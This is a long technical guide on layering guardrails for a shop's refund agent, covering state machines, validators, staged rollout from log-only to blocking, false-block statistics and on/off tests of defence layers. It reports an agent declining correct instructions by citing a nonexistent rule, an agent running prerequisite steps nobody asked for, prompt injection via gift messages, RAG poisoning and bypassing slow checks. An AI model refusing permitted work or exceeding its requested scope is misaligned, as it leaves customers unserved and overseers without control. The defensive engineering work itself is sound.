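**An error in the state machine can block correct work.** In 1,280 episodes with Qwen3-235B behind the gate, the agent skipped 68 steps it should have carried out. The machine had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. A model had built the machine from the project plan and made errors such as keeping a cancelled step as a prerequisite.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced errors into the state on purpose. With an average of 0.8 errors per episode, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with 6.5 errors it fell to 6%. Falsely marking a step as done was especially harmful. All 12 episodes in which this was the only error failed, usually because the agent followed the wrong directive and skipped the step.

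Rebuilding the state from stored receipts would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed. The shop should therefore keep every receipt and regularly recalculate each case's state from them. Before the shop uses the state machine, a script can also check that every state is reachable and that every state except "closed" has a way out.

**A request can reach the wrong step.** A language model matched each user message to a step. When another model reworded the requests, 2.4% of them went to the wrong step. For example, the matcher confused "the major equipment acquisition" with a neighbouring equipment order. The agent then received a wrong instruction that was stated as certain. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives, but didn't drop with the transcript or the checklist.

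The refund agent doesn't need such a matcher for refusals, because each tool call contains an order number. But a directive about "the order" could still refer to the wrong one, so the directive should name the product. If the product doesn't match the customer's complaint, the agent can ask her about it.

**A refusal can go unnoticed.** In one set-up, the agent learned of a refusal only with the next message, and by then 70 of 86 refused steps had looked completed to the user. When the agent got the refusal before finishing its reply, none of the 89 refused steps looked completed. The refund agent gets refusals as tool results within the same run, so it can correct itself before it answers the customer.

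**A gate can't make the agent act.** In 17 of the 68 missing steps, the agent declined a correct instruction to go ahead, often citing a rule that didn't exist. The shop can set a time limit for each state and escalate a case that hasn't been refunded within a day of becoming eligible. Code can also take steps that need no judgement, such as sending a standard email after a payment.

**A gate that checks only the order of steps can allow steps nobody asked for.** In a version with real tools, the user asked Qwen3.6-35B for steps that were still blocked. The agent ran the missing prerequisites and then the requested step, and the gate allowed every call. With a stricter gate that accepted only the requested step, success was 96% instead of 88%, although with 50 episodes each the difference could be chance. In the shop, a customer might only ask whether her kettle qualifies for a refund, and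 the agent could verify her, look up the order and pay the refund. The button that asks her to confirm the refund prevents this.

### Exits for unforeseen cases

Eventually, a customer will write about a situation that the machine has no state for, such as a kettle that someone else bought for her or a refund that her bank has already reversed. Without an exit, the agent would keep trying calls that the harness blocks, or make a permitted call that doesn't fit the case.

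The agent can therefore escalate from any open state by returning `cannot_decide` as its outcome. This is the only transition that needs no receipt. Escalating pays out no money and reveals no information, so a mistaken or manipulated model can at worst create work for the staff. The harness also escalates automatically after three refused refunds or when an approval request expires.

The employee needs to see the current state, the receipts and the conversation. Once the problem is solved, she can close the case or return it to a state she chooses. The system should record her decision in a receipt with her name and the reason, or nobody will be able to explain later how the case reached that state.

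The shop can find where the machine is incomplete by counting escalations. If 30 of 1,000 cases (an invented figure) concern gifts, it should add a way to verify the buyer. If only one does, an employee can handle it.

### Adding the machine in four steps

1. **Record the state.** The harness calculates the state from receipts and logs every call that the machine would refuse. The agent behaves as before.
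2. **Show it to the model.** Before each model call, the harness adds a line such as "Verified. The kettle arrived 41 days ago, so it does not qualify. Explain the 30-day limit." Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction like this works better than a bare status. A customer could type a fake line, but without a receipt it wouldn't change the stored state.
3. **Refuse calls that don't fit.** The shop can begin with lookups before verification and leave the other tools unrestricted. Each refusal should name the current state and the missing step.
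4. **Split the prompt by state.** The model then gets only the instructions and tools it needs at that point.

The last step has to wait until the refusals work. Once the shop removes the supervisor rule from the prompt for verified cases, the model can't follow the rule in those cases, so code must enforce it.

Some instructions should stay in every version of the prompt, including those on the tone of voice, the 30-day limit and the option to escalate. Otherwise, the agent couldn't explain the policy to a customer who asks about a second order just after receiving her refund.

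Zhang and colleagues didn't test split prompts, so the evidence for the first three steps doesn't extend to the fourth. The refund agent would gain little from splitting its prompt, which has only six rules, but an agent with a 20-page prompt might gain much more.

### Changing the machine while cases are open

Suppose the shop adds a "return received" state because it now wants expensive items back before it refunds customers, and 14 cases are awaiting approval that day. Those cases would have no record of a return, so under the new machine, customers who had followed the old rules would have to wait.

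The database should therefore store each case's version number, which `advance` reads on line 3. Open cases finish under the version they started with, and new cases use the new version. The harness must use the same number to pick the directives and any split prompt, or the model could get instructions for a state that doesn't exist in that case's version. The shop can delete the old version once no open case uses it.

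If the old machine has a security gap, the shop should immediately move every open case to the new one, recalculating each case's state from the receipts. Any case that fits none of the new states goes to an employee. Lowering the refund limit doesn't require a new version of the machine, because the limit belongs in the validator, which applies the current limit to every case.

If a customer replies to a case that closed under a version the shop has since deleted, the harness opens a new case in the received state. The old payment record still counts, so the customer can't get a second refund for the same order.

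## Testing a check and switching it from logging to blocking

A new check can do harm on its first day. If the refund validator misreads the courier's dates, it will refuse every customer, and the shop may learn of it only from complaints. Each check should therefore start on recorded runs, where a mistake affects nobody, and start blocking in stages:

| Stage | What must be true before the next stage | Who decides |
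|---|---|---|
| Replay on stored traces | The check refuses the known wrong actions and no correct ones, and passes the constructed tests | The programmer |
| Log-only mode on live traffic | Someone has reviewed every logged refusal, and false blocks are below the agreed limit | The refund manager |
| Blocking for some customers or one tool | The agent copes with refusals, and customers get what the shop owes them as often as before | The refund manager, with a colleague who didn't write the check |
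| Full blocking | – | Anyone on duty can switch the check back |

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for rule-based checks on company agents. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which covers task-routing software, adds that a team should set its conditions before testing. Otherwise, the people who built the check can adjust the conditions to fit the results.

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) set three conditions for switching on a program that checks a live agent system's output for invented content. Wu chose them before looking at the logs. No recurring false alarm could remain, the program had to have made a confirmed catch or raised no alarms, and it had to use almost no resources on days without alarms. It raised no alarms for 26 days, so Wu switched it on. It then raised none in 12 recorded days, and Wu reported its precision (the share of alarms that are right) as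 undefined instead of claiming 100%. This was one researcher with one system, but the method would suit the shop too.

### Replaying the stored traces

Replay means running the new check on the tool calls in old traces and recording the results. In the invented baseline, the refund validator should block refunds in 32 of the 50 wrong runs and in none of the 950 correct runs. The other 18 wrong runs broke none of its rules.

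The validator needs the facts as they stood when the agent made the call. Today's database already contains the $80 refund for the kettle, so a replay against it would count that refund as an earlier one and wrongly refuse the call. Sankar and colleagues stored the relevant facts with each decision, and their replay reproduced all 7,720 decisions from the live runs. The shop's old traces have no such record, so its script has to ignore refunds made after the call and count the days up to the date of the call.

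Even if the check blocks none of the 950 correct runs in the replay, its true false-block rate could be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of no false blocks in 950 runs is (1 − *p*)^950, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 950. At 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most about 0.3%, or three honest customers in 1,000. If only 600 of those runs (also an invented number) included a refund request, the limit is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5% of runs with a refund request.

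This calculation assumes independent runs that resemble future traffic. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against unauthorized access to web services, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and an upper limit of 0.22% on the false-block rate, slightly more cautious than the 0.17% from the formula above. But a traffic generator produced those requests, and a separate test with a real browser reached parts of the services that the synthetic tests had missed. *ToolContractGate* (2026) warns that its 900 test records repeat just 45 cases, only ten of them safe. Ten different cases without a false block would only rule out false-block rates above about 26%, however often the team repeated them.

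### When a refusal would have changed the run

A replay is reliable only up to the first refusal. Suppose the agent in an old trace requested a $120 refund for an $80 kettle, the payment went through, and the agent emailed the customer and closed the ticket. With the validator on, the agent would have received a refusal instead of a payment reference. It might then have requested the correct $80 or told the customer that she couldn't have a refund. The trace doesn't show which it would have done, because its later calls followed a payment that the validator would have blocked.

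*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) uses replay to estimate what parts of an agent contribute, and it reports the same limitation. Its estimates assume that changing the agent does not change later actions and observations. The shop should therefore count only the first refusal in each trace and treat the rest of the run as unknown.

To find out what the agent would have done, the shop can restart it from that point in a test environment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for this:

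1. Repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, and confirm that every response matches the recording exactly.
2. Replace the next action and let the agent continue live, five times.
3. Do the same with the agent's original action, another five times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Step 3 is necessary because the agent might have recovered by itself, or done better just because it got another attempt. In the shop's case, step 2 would return the refusal in place of the $120 payment. If four of those five continuations end correctly and only one of the others does, the refusal probably helped, though five runs are too few to be sure. The shop would also need a model to play the customer, and real customers might be less patient.

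### Constructed tests for rare faults

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 runs. At 50 runs a day (an invented figure), that would take the shop two months, so it has to construct rare cases itself.

The simplest method is to take a correct request and damage one piece of evidence at a time. Starting with the $80 refund for the kettle that arrived 12 days ago, the tests might be:

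| Change to the evidence | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Allow |
| The order belongs to someone else | Refuse, "identity" |
| The kettle arrived 31 days ago | Refuse, "date" |
| The customer paid only $79 | Refuse, "amount" |
| The order has an earlier refund | Refuse, "repeat" |
| The arrival date is missing | Refuse or send to a person |
| The database doesn't respond | Refuse |

Each test case should break only one rule, so that only the check for that rule can catch it. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) broke a valid run in seven ways, and the checks caught all seven, each through the right rule. A $120 refund request for a kettle that arrived 41 days ago would be a poor test of the date rule, because the amount rule would refuse the request even if the date rule did nothing.

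The shop should also deliberately break the check itself. If a programmer deletes the date rule, the validator should allow the 31-day refund and the constructed test should fail. If the test still passes, it does not test the date rule. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) distinguishes breaking the check from damaging the evidence, and several earlier studies of checkers did the latter.

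Wu applied the second method to every detector because 67 checks in the same system had once processed empty text for months without anyone noticing. Other safeguards can also miss such checks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers planted seven tests that could never fail among AI-built proof checkers. The existing safeguards accepted all seven, but accepted none after the researchers added a specific check for such tests.

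Someone other than the programmer should choose some of the faults used to test a check. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a suite of checks that had passed its own certification but caught only five of ten faults specified by a reader who hadn't designed its test cases. No test triggered three of the missed faults, and the other two corrupted internal data that no test examined.

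### Test sets for mistakes and for attacks

The shop needs separate test sets for ordinary mistakes and for prompt injection. The 32 wrong refunds, a sample of correct ones and the constructed cases make a good first set for mistakes. To test for injection, the shop can plant instructions in gift messages and run the whole agent in the test environment. Testing the validator alone would reveal little, because it never reads gift messages.

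Some examples should stay unused until the final test, since a rule will do well on the cases that inspired it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles this for a guardrail on its customer-facing agents. A new version must pass three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of live traffic. Uber keeps all variants of an attack together, either in the examples used to write rules or in those used to test them.

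Error rates on constructed test sets don't carry over to live traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) makes this point about its own 29 cases, some of which the researchers designed to evade the guard. At Uber, the chosen method wrongly blocked 3.6% of acceptable messages in the benchmark and wrongly allowed 4.7% of those it should have blocked. Pal and colleagues report production rates below 1% and 2%, respectively.

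Each test should also record whether the agent finished the customer's case correctly. A stricter check can make an agent safer but less useful, as happened when LeanGuard allowed no writes. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compares five increasingly strict sets of rules. Moving from the third set to the fourth prevented significantly more misuse, but the agents also completed significantly fewer tasks.

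Task success alone isn't enough either. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) had models regenerate one sensitive action in a recorded run, then replayed the rest. The task still passed its final check in 51 of 78 cases, but in 23 of those 51 the sensitive action or its effect was wrong. The models had nearly always called the right tool. The shop could miss this kind of error if it counted a kettle refund as successful when the agent had recorded it against the toaster order.

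### Log-only mode on live traffic

Log-only mode exposes the check to new customers, slow databases and changes since the old traces, while every action still goes ahead.

Some products have a log-only mode built in. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a team can set each rule to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The service counts the requests where a log-only rule would have changed the decision, and separately counts incomplete evaluations. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* similarly recommends reporting what would be blocked before turning on enforcement, and UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* describes a "Log" action as an alternative to "Block".

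These settings are easy to confuse. In AWS's service, a new rule blocks unless someone sets it to log-only. The group of rules has a separate setting with the same name, and if that is log-only, even the active rules block nothing. In ai-tool-guard, an open-source library, "dry run" evaluates the rules but skips the tool call itself, so a shop that used it on live traffic would pay no refunds.

AWS describes a sustained count of zero as the sign that a rule won't block current traffic. But the refund validator should log about 32 refusals per 1,000 runs if customers and the agent behave as before, so a count of zero would suggest that it isn't working.

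Someone then has to decide which logged refusals were right. For example, *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a guard called Nous that ran in log-only mode beside an older rule system for more than 11 days and 30,204 calls. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the old rules had allowed. The developer reviewed a sample of these and judged them all harmful. Nous would also have wrongly blocked four legitimate calls. Nous then replaced the old system as the main guard, with no reported problems.

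The developer knew Nous's verdicts while reviewing them, which could have biased the result. Comparing two systems also can't reveal cases that both got wrong. Uber uses a better procedure, in which a stronger model labels the interactions without access to the guardrail's decisions, and reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements. The shop could have an employee review a mix of refused and allowed refunds with the verdicts hidden.

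If the shop edits a rule during this stage, it should replay the logged traffic against the new version before continuing, as CapFence's *observe mode rollout* recommends for its own tool.

### Adding up false blocks

Several checks can together block too many customers even if each one's rate of false blocks is acceptable. If three independent checks each block 1% of correct runs, 97.0% of those runs (0.99³) pass all three. The checks together block the other 3.0%, which is 30 honest customers in 1,000.

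Bhavsar gives a more extreme example in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide published by the software company Splunk. Five checks that each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests would together block 41%. He recommends keeping the combined rate below 2%. The guide offers no evidence for that number, but a limit on the combined rate makes sense. With three independent checks, each could then wrongly block about 0.7% of legitimate requests.

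The checks may not be independent. If all three block the same customers because an arrival date is missing, the combined rate stays near 1%. The shop should count runs with at least one false block instead of adding the separate rates.

A larger share of a check's refusals will also be mistaken when bad actions are rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge flagged 95.4% of bad runs and 5.6% of good ones. With 8.1% of runs bad, about 60% of its alerts were right. If the shop's email judge had the same error rates and 20 of 1,000 emails promised too much, it would stop 19 bad emails and 55 good ones, so only about a quarter of its refusals would be right.

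### Blocking for some customers first

The shop can measure false blocks in log-only mode, but to see how the agent and the customers react to a refusal, it has to turn on blocking for part of its traffic. It could start with refunds while the email judge keeps logging, or with a random group of customers.

The shop should assign customers rather than individual runs to the group, because otherwise a dishonest customer could keep starting new chats until one had no validator. The group also has to be large enough to produce refusals to study. At 50 runs a day, 10% of customers would produce about one correct refusal a week, while half would produce five or six. This stage is too short to measure a false-block rate of 0.3%, so the shop should use it to read what happened after each refusal and compare completed cases between the two groups.

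If even one bad call to an action could do harm the shop can't accept, the check on that action shouldn't wait weeks for these results. It can send doubtful cases to a person from the first day, so that an error in the check delays a request instead of wrongly refusing it.

A limit that covers a period can block requests as soon as someone enables it, if it counts earlier usage. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway with limits like this, and the shop's $200 limit over 30 days works the same way. If a customer received $180 the week before the limit took effect, her request for another $30 on the first day would go to review.

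Before turning on full blocking, the shop needs a setting that the agent can't change and that returns the check to log-only mode without a new code release. The shop should also be able to pause the refund tool, because returning to log-only mode lets wrong refunds through again. Uber keeps the previous version of its rules to restore if a new version causes problems.

The switch from logging to blocking needs its own test. Before turning blocking on, Wu discovered that the program never loaded the file with that setting, so it would have stayed in log-only mode. After the fix, the program's findings affected quality scores according to reports, but the scores didn't change. The shop should send the validator a refund request it must refuse, as guardscope does before each run, and confirm that no money leaves. A daily request for a test order that arrived 41 days ago would be enough.

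Uber's published deployment went through the same stages, and people approved each new version before it went live. Pal and colleagues report encouragingly low error rates, but not the number of interactions they are based on. The guardrail checks users' messages and the agents' final replies, not tool calls, so the rates are weak evidence of how well a refund validator would work.

### Monitoring a check that blocks

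The validator already logs the facts, the failed rules and the rule version. The shop should add the model and tool versions, the mode, the time taken and, later, the outcome, such as a complaint or an employee's decision to pay after all. Pal and colleagues keep raw conversations out of routine metrics and delete retained samples after a fixed period. A shop with customer data should do the same.

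Delay matters less for refunds than for chat replies. Uber's guardrail uses a model that outputs a single token, and 90% of its calls finished within about 61 milliseconds at up to 50 requests per second. Customers wouldn't notice this delay in a run lasting many seconds. Bhavsar suggests letting requests through when a check exceeds 200 milliseconds. A refund service shouldn't do this, because an attacker could then get past the check by slowing it down.

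Most checks cost little if they use code before calling a language model. BACGUARD made 88–90% of its decisions without one. For checks that need a model to interpret text, *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports costs of 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per test case with GPT-4.1. At that price, 1,000 test cases would cost $3 to $12, although staff time for reviews could cost far more.

These are the main signs of trouble:

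| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Refusals rise suddenly | A changed data format, a new model, or an attack |
| Refusals stop | A disconnected check, or an agent that has improved |
| The agent repeats refused calls | A refusal message that doesn't explain what to do next |
| More customers abandon their cases | False blocks, or a confusing reply after a refusal |
| The review queue grows | Rules that send too many ordinary cases to people |

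With 350 runs a week, the shop should expect about 11 correct refusals. If nothing has changed, a week will rarely have more than 20 and almost never have none. If a week does have none, the daily test refund can show whether the check has broken or the agent has improved.

Repeated blocked calls are worth investigating. Anand and colleagues found that agents often kept requesting blocked calls and never finished the task. Their system, MENTOR, blocks calls but also suggests a permitted next step and prevents the agent from ending while required work remains. On retail tasks adapted from τ²-bench, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21% without MENTOR to 40% with it. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the blocking, but MENTOR also did better than three other guards in tests on open-weight models.

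A long review queue makes approvals less reliable, and *VeriWeave Govern* warns that overloaded teams may also bypass the check. It recommends monitoring waiting times and unnecessary reviews.

### Testing again after a change

A check can stop working properly even if nobody edits it. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) lists faults that ordinary changes can introduce, including a removed tool, an accidentally relaxed restriction and a deleted instruction. In Wu's system, the program recognized three labels for a failed job, but other parts had started using different ones, so it could have reported no serious problems on a day when every job failed.

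The shop should rerun different tests depending on what changed:

- **A new model:** the whole agent on both test sets, because it may propose different calls and react differently to refusals. With LeanGuard and its feedback, one of Sankar and colleagues' models solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks than without a guard, while another solved 6.5 points fewer. Some of this may be chance, but the average over all the models would have hidden it.
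- **A changed tool or database:** the constructed tests, especially those with missing or damaged evidence. If the courier renames its arrival field, the validator could refuse every refund.
- **A new policy:** a replay with the new rule, then log-only mode beside the old rule, which keeps blocking until the new one is ready.

A small correction can go through the stages quickly, but the shop shouldn't skip the refund that the validator must refuse.

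### Deleting the old prompt sentence

Once the validator blocks every refund above the price paid, the shop may want to delete "never refund more than the customer paid" from the prompt. It should first test the shorter prompt on half of its customers while the validator keeps blocking for everyone. If the agent proposes excessive refunds more often without the sentence, the sentence should stay because it still prevents refused calls and confused replies. The sentence about the 30-day limit should stay whatever the test shows.

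Deleting a sentence from the prompt also makes it riskier to switch the check back to log-only mode, because neither the code nor the prompt would then forbid a $120 refund for an $80 kettle. The shop should wait until the validator has blocked reliably for a few months before deleting it, and store the sentence with the switch so that turning off blocking also puts it back in the prompt.

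## Measuring what each layer adds, alone and with the others

The shop has now tested its validator, schema and state machine one at a time, but those tests don't measure what the three achieve together. Two layers may catch the same wrong refund, and another wrong refund may get past all three.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Designers of guardrails often call their layers independent. They may mean that each layer works without the others installed, or that the layers' misses are statistically unrelated, so that when one layer misses a wrong action, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it too.

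The shop can check the design by reading its own code. The validator works alone because it needs only the database. The state machine isn't fully independent, because it uses the refund service's result to move a case to "eligible".

The shop has to measure whether the layers' misses are related, because even programs that share no code can miss the same refunds. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of wrong refunds get past both, but if they miss the same refunds, 10% do.

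### What the three layers catch

The finished refund service would stop all 32 forbidden refunds among the shop's 50 wrong runs, so the state machine would add nothing to that count. Few teams start with such a complete validator, so suppose the shop's first version was simpler (all figures in this example are invented). It tests the delivery date, the amount and whether the database already contains a refund, and it also applies the amount limit to order updates. It has no identity test, no total per customer and no reservations. For this count, the state machine also works alone, using only the receipts for verification and payment.

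| Class | Runs | Validator | Schema | State machine | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an amount or eligibility rule | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Before verification, or repeated | 12 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Misread free-text outcome | 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Permitted, but not what the customer wanted | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 26 | 7 | 11 | 37 |

In the first class, the validator misses two $170 refunds that a customer got on separate orders without a supervisor's approval. In the second, it catches four repeated refunds but none of the seven that the agent issued before verification. The state machine catches all 11. Both layers miss the last run, in which two chats requested the same refund at almost the same time. In the third class, the validator stops three order updates that would have recorded more than the customer paid, and the schema prevents the same three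 errors and four others.

The three layers' totals add up to 44, but that counts seven runs twice. The validator and the state machine both catch four of them, and the validator and the schema both catch three. Together the layers catch 37 runs and miss 13. Ten of the 13 are refunds the customer didn't want. They break no rule, follow the right order and have a valid format, so improving any of the three layers wouldn't help, but the button that asks the customer to confirm her refund might. If it caught eight of the ten, it would add more catches than either the schema or the state machine adds to the validator.

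### Why multiplying miss rates doesn't work

Alone, the validator misses 24 of the 50 runs, the schema 43 and the state machine 39. Together, they miss 13. Multiplying their individual miss rates gives 0.48 × 0.86 × 0.78, or about 0.322, which overestimates the combined misses at 16.1.

Together, the layers catch more wrong runs than predicted because they catch different kinds of errors. The state machine catches 22% of all wrong runs but 29% of those the validator misses, since the validator has already caught most of the wrong amounts and dates.

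This advantage disappears within a single class. If the shop multiplies the miss rates class by class, it gets 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 10 misses, or 12.3 in total, slightly fewer than the actual 13. With so few runs, the difference means little. But the low total clearly comes from the mix of classes, which can change. If next month's wrong runs were all refunds that customers didn't want, the three layers would catch none.

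### The eight-way test

To measure how layers combine, the shop can test every combination of on and off. With three layers there are 2³, or eight:

| Layers switched on | Wrong runs caught |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Validator | 26 |
| Schema | 7 |
| State machine | 11 |
| Validator and schema | 30 |
| Validator and state machine | 33 |
| Schema and state machine | 18 |
| All three | 37 |

A layer's contribution is the difference between two rows that differ only in that layer. The validator catches 26 runs alone but contributes only 37 − 18 = 19 if the shop adds it last. The schema contributes 7 alone and 4 if added last, and the state machine contributes 11 alone and 7 if added last. A team with no guardrails needs the figure for each layer alone, while a team wondering whether it can remove a layer needs the figure for adding that layer last.

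The table also gives the interaction between two layers, which is the effect of one layer when the other is on minus its effect when the other is off. For the validator and the state machine, this is (33 − 11) − (26 − 0) = −4. A negative number means the two layers overlap. The number would be positive if one layer helped the other catch more.

The easiest way to fill in the table is to run all three layers over the stored traces, save each verdict separately, and use a script to work out every combination. But the agent might have acted differently after the first refusal, so the shop also needs complete runs in a test environment. Running the 50 wrong cases and 100 correct ones three times under each of the eight combinations takes 3,600 runs. Collecting 1,000 live runs for each combination would take 160 days at 50 runs a day, and would expose some customers to an agent without guardrails.

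Each new layer doubles the number of combinations to test, so five layers need 32 tests. A team can reduce this to 12 by testing the agent with no layers, with all five, with each layer alone, and with each layer removed in turn from the full set. Two defences have only four combinations, and *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tests all of them, using versions of one server with neither defence, each one alone, and both.

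As in its earlier tests, the shop should also record false blocks and completed cases for each combination.

### Which layer to install first

The validator comes first because it catches the most runs and, at the shop's estimated costs per class, prevents $1,505 of the $2,680 loss. With the validator running, the state machine would prevent another $560 and the schema another $60.

The state machine saves more than the schema but takes much longer to build. If the schema takes one day and the state machine 15 (also invented figures), the schema saves $60 per day of building and the state machine about $37. The state machine also depends on the other layers, because it escalates a case when the agent returns `cannot_decide`, an outcome that comes from the schema. The shop should therefore install the validator first, then the schema, then the state machine.

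The shop should repeat the calculation after each step, because the counts are small. Four extra catches in 1,000 runs could reflect a true rate anywhere from 1 to 10 per 1,000. The ranking excludes actions that need a guard from the start because of the harm their worst call could do.

A schema has to be added before any layer that gets its facts from the model's text. The refund tool already receives the order number and amount as separate fields, so the validator can work without a schema for the closing message. If the agent had no refund tool and the shop's code paid whatever amount it found in the closing sentence, the validator would check a parser's guess. If the agent wrote "Refunded $80, not the $120 she asked for" and the parser picked out $120, the validator would test the wrong amount.

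*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's actions with written specifications. When the researchers stopped the monitor from splitting commands and scripts into named values, the share of violations it caught fell by 31.9 percentage points, which suggests how much this kind of structure can matter.

*NRT-Bench* (2026) may contain another case. In simulated control rooms, the same set of guardrails reduced successful attacks by 16.7 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, but increased them by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests a plausible but untested explanation: Haiku more often expressed harmful steps in ordinary prose, which the guardrails didn't detect as requests for action. Either way, a team that changes its model should repeat the on/off test.

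### What "off" means

Switching a layer off is less simple than it sounds when the layer receives only some of the traffic. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested this on BARBICAN, a gateway for tool calls from their own research group, using 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN's early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline prompts to a classifier. The classifier's apparent contribution depended on what happened to those prompts without it:

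| Borderline prompts when the classifier is off | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Go on as if allowed | 674 |
| Stay unresolved, which usually means a block | 135 |
| Follow the gateway's fallback, which treats them as attacks | 12 |

A team could choose any of these and report the result as the classifier's contribution.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend a second test, in which the layer stays on but always gives the same answer. When the classifier always answered "malicious", 12 decisions changed, all for the better, and when it always answered "benign", 140 changed, all for the worse. A classifier in that position could therefore affect at most 152 decisions. All 152 prompts were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "malicious".

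The classifier's position limited its effect more than its quality did. About 97% of the borderline prompts were attacks, and the gateway blocked nearly all of them regardless of the classifier's output. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced it with a much stronger classifier, only 16 decisions changed. The stronger classifier changed 1,015 decisions when they used it in an earlier stage, where it influenced which prompts counted as borderline.

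The shop's email judge also receives only the emails that code hasn't already rejected. The shop can compare it with a judge that approves every email and one that rejects every email. If either does as well as the real judge, the shop can save the cost of the model.

Counting which layer stopped each attack can't replace these tests. In Fokou's system, fixed rules decided 43 attacks, classifiers 163, a language model 73 and a person 1. These counts add up to 280, although the system blocked only 277. They also credit only the first layer to flag each attack, so they don't show how many attacks the later layers would have caught alone. The shop's validator would get credit for 26 runs if it came first and 19 if it came last.

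### Published tests of layered defences

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. For 16 of them, researchers had measured the contributions of parts by removing or isolating them, but only one report fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed stage. Tests of every on/off combination of layers seem to be rare.

One appears in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on a system that answers questions about building rules. It isn't an agent with tools, but the test has the same design as the shop's. An attacker added false documents about 72 of the questions. The three defences were a filter on the source of each document, a comparison with a table of official values, and a check that the evidence supported the answer. These are five of the eight results,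 for the attacked questions only:

| Defences switched on | Attacker's answer given | Question refused | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

With all the guardrails on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered far fewer questions correctly than with the source filter alone, and fewer even than with no guardrails, because the answer check refused most questions. The source filter added 43.5 points of accuracy on its own and 9.7 when added last. Adding the table of official values never changed accuracy by more than 2.8 points.

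Some false claims also got past all three defences. The system had copied them into its own summaries of how terms relate, and none of the defences stopped that text from reaching the model.

Wen and colleagues provide a smaller test on AgentDojo. AgentSys, their system, has separate worker agents read tool results and pass only fixed fields to the main agent, which isolates the main agent from untrusted text. It also has checks, namely a validator for commands and a sanitizer that cleans suspicious results. The share of successful injections was:

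| | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 30.66% | 2.19% |
| With checks | 8.62% | 0.78% |

If the two defences' misses were unrelated, multiplying would give 0.62%, close to the measured 0.78%. The checks' main benefit, which the attack rate doesn't show, is that adding them to isolation raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 56.1% to 64.4%. Fixed tests like this one tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers who know how it works can keep refining their attacks until some succeed.

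Defences can also work well together when each covers a different attack route. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined signed messages between agents, cleaned tool results, narrower permissions and a detector for unusual behaviour. The injection success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, and a workflow of six agents took 4.7% longer.

A layer's value may also depend on what the team measures. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), the agent completed as many tasks without the code that approves actions, but it broke policy more often. A team that counted only completed tasks might have deleted that code.

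### Programs that fail together

Engineers dealt with correlated failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This makes a system much more reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million random tests and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

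Six of the versions never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. If their failures had been unrelated, more than one version would have failed on about 127 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many, and on two of those tests, eight versions failed.

The programmers had often made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more versions. Common failures occurred across the two universities, so similar training at one place can't explain them all. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others.

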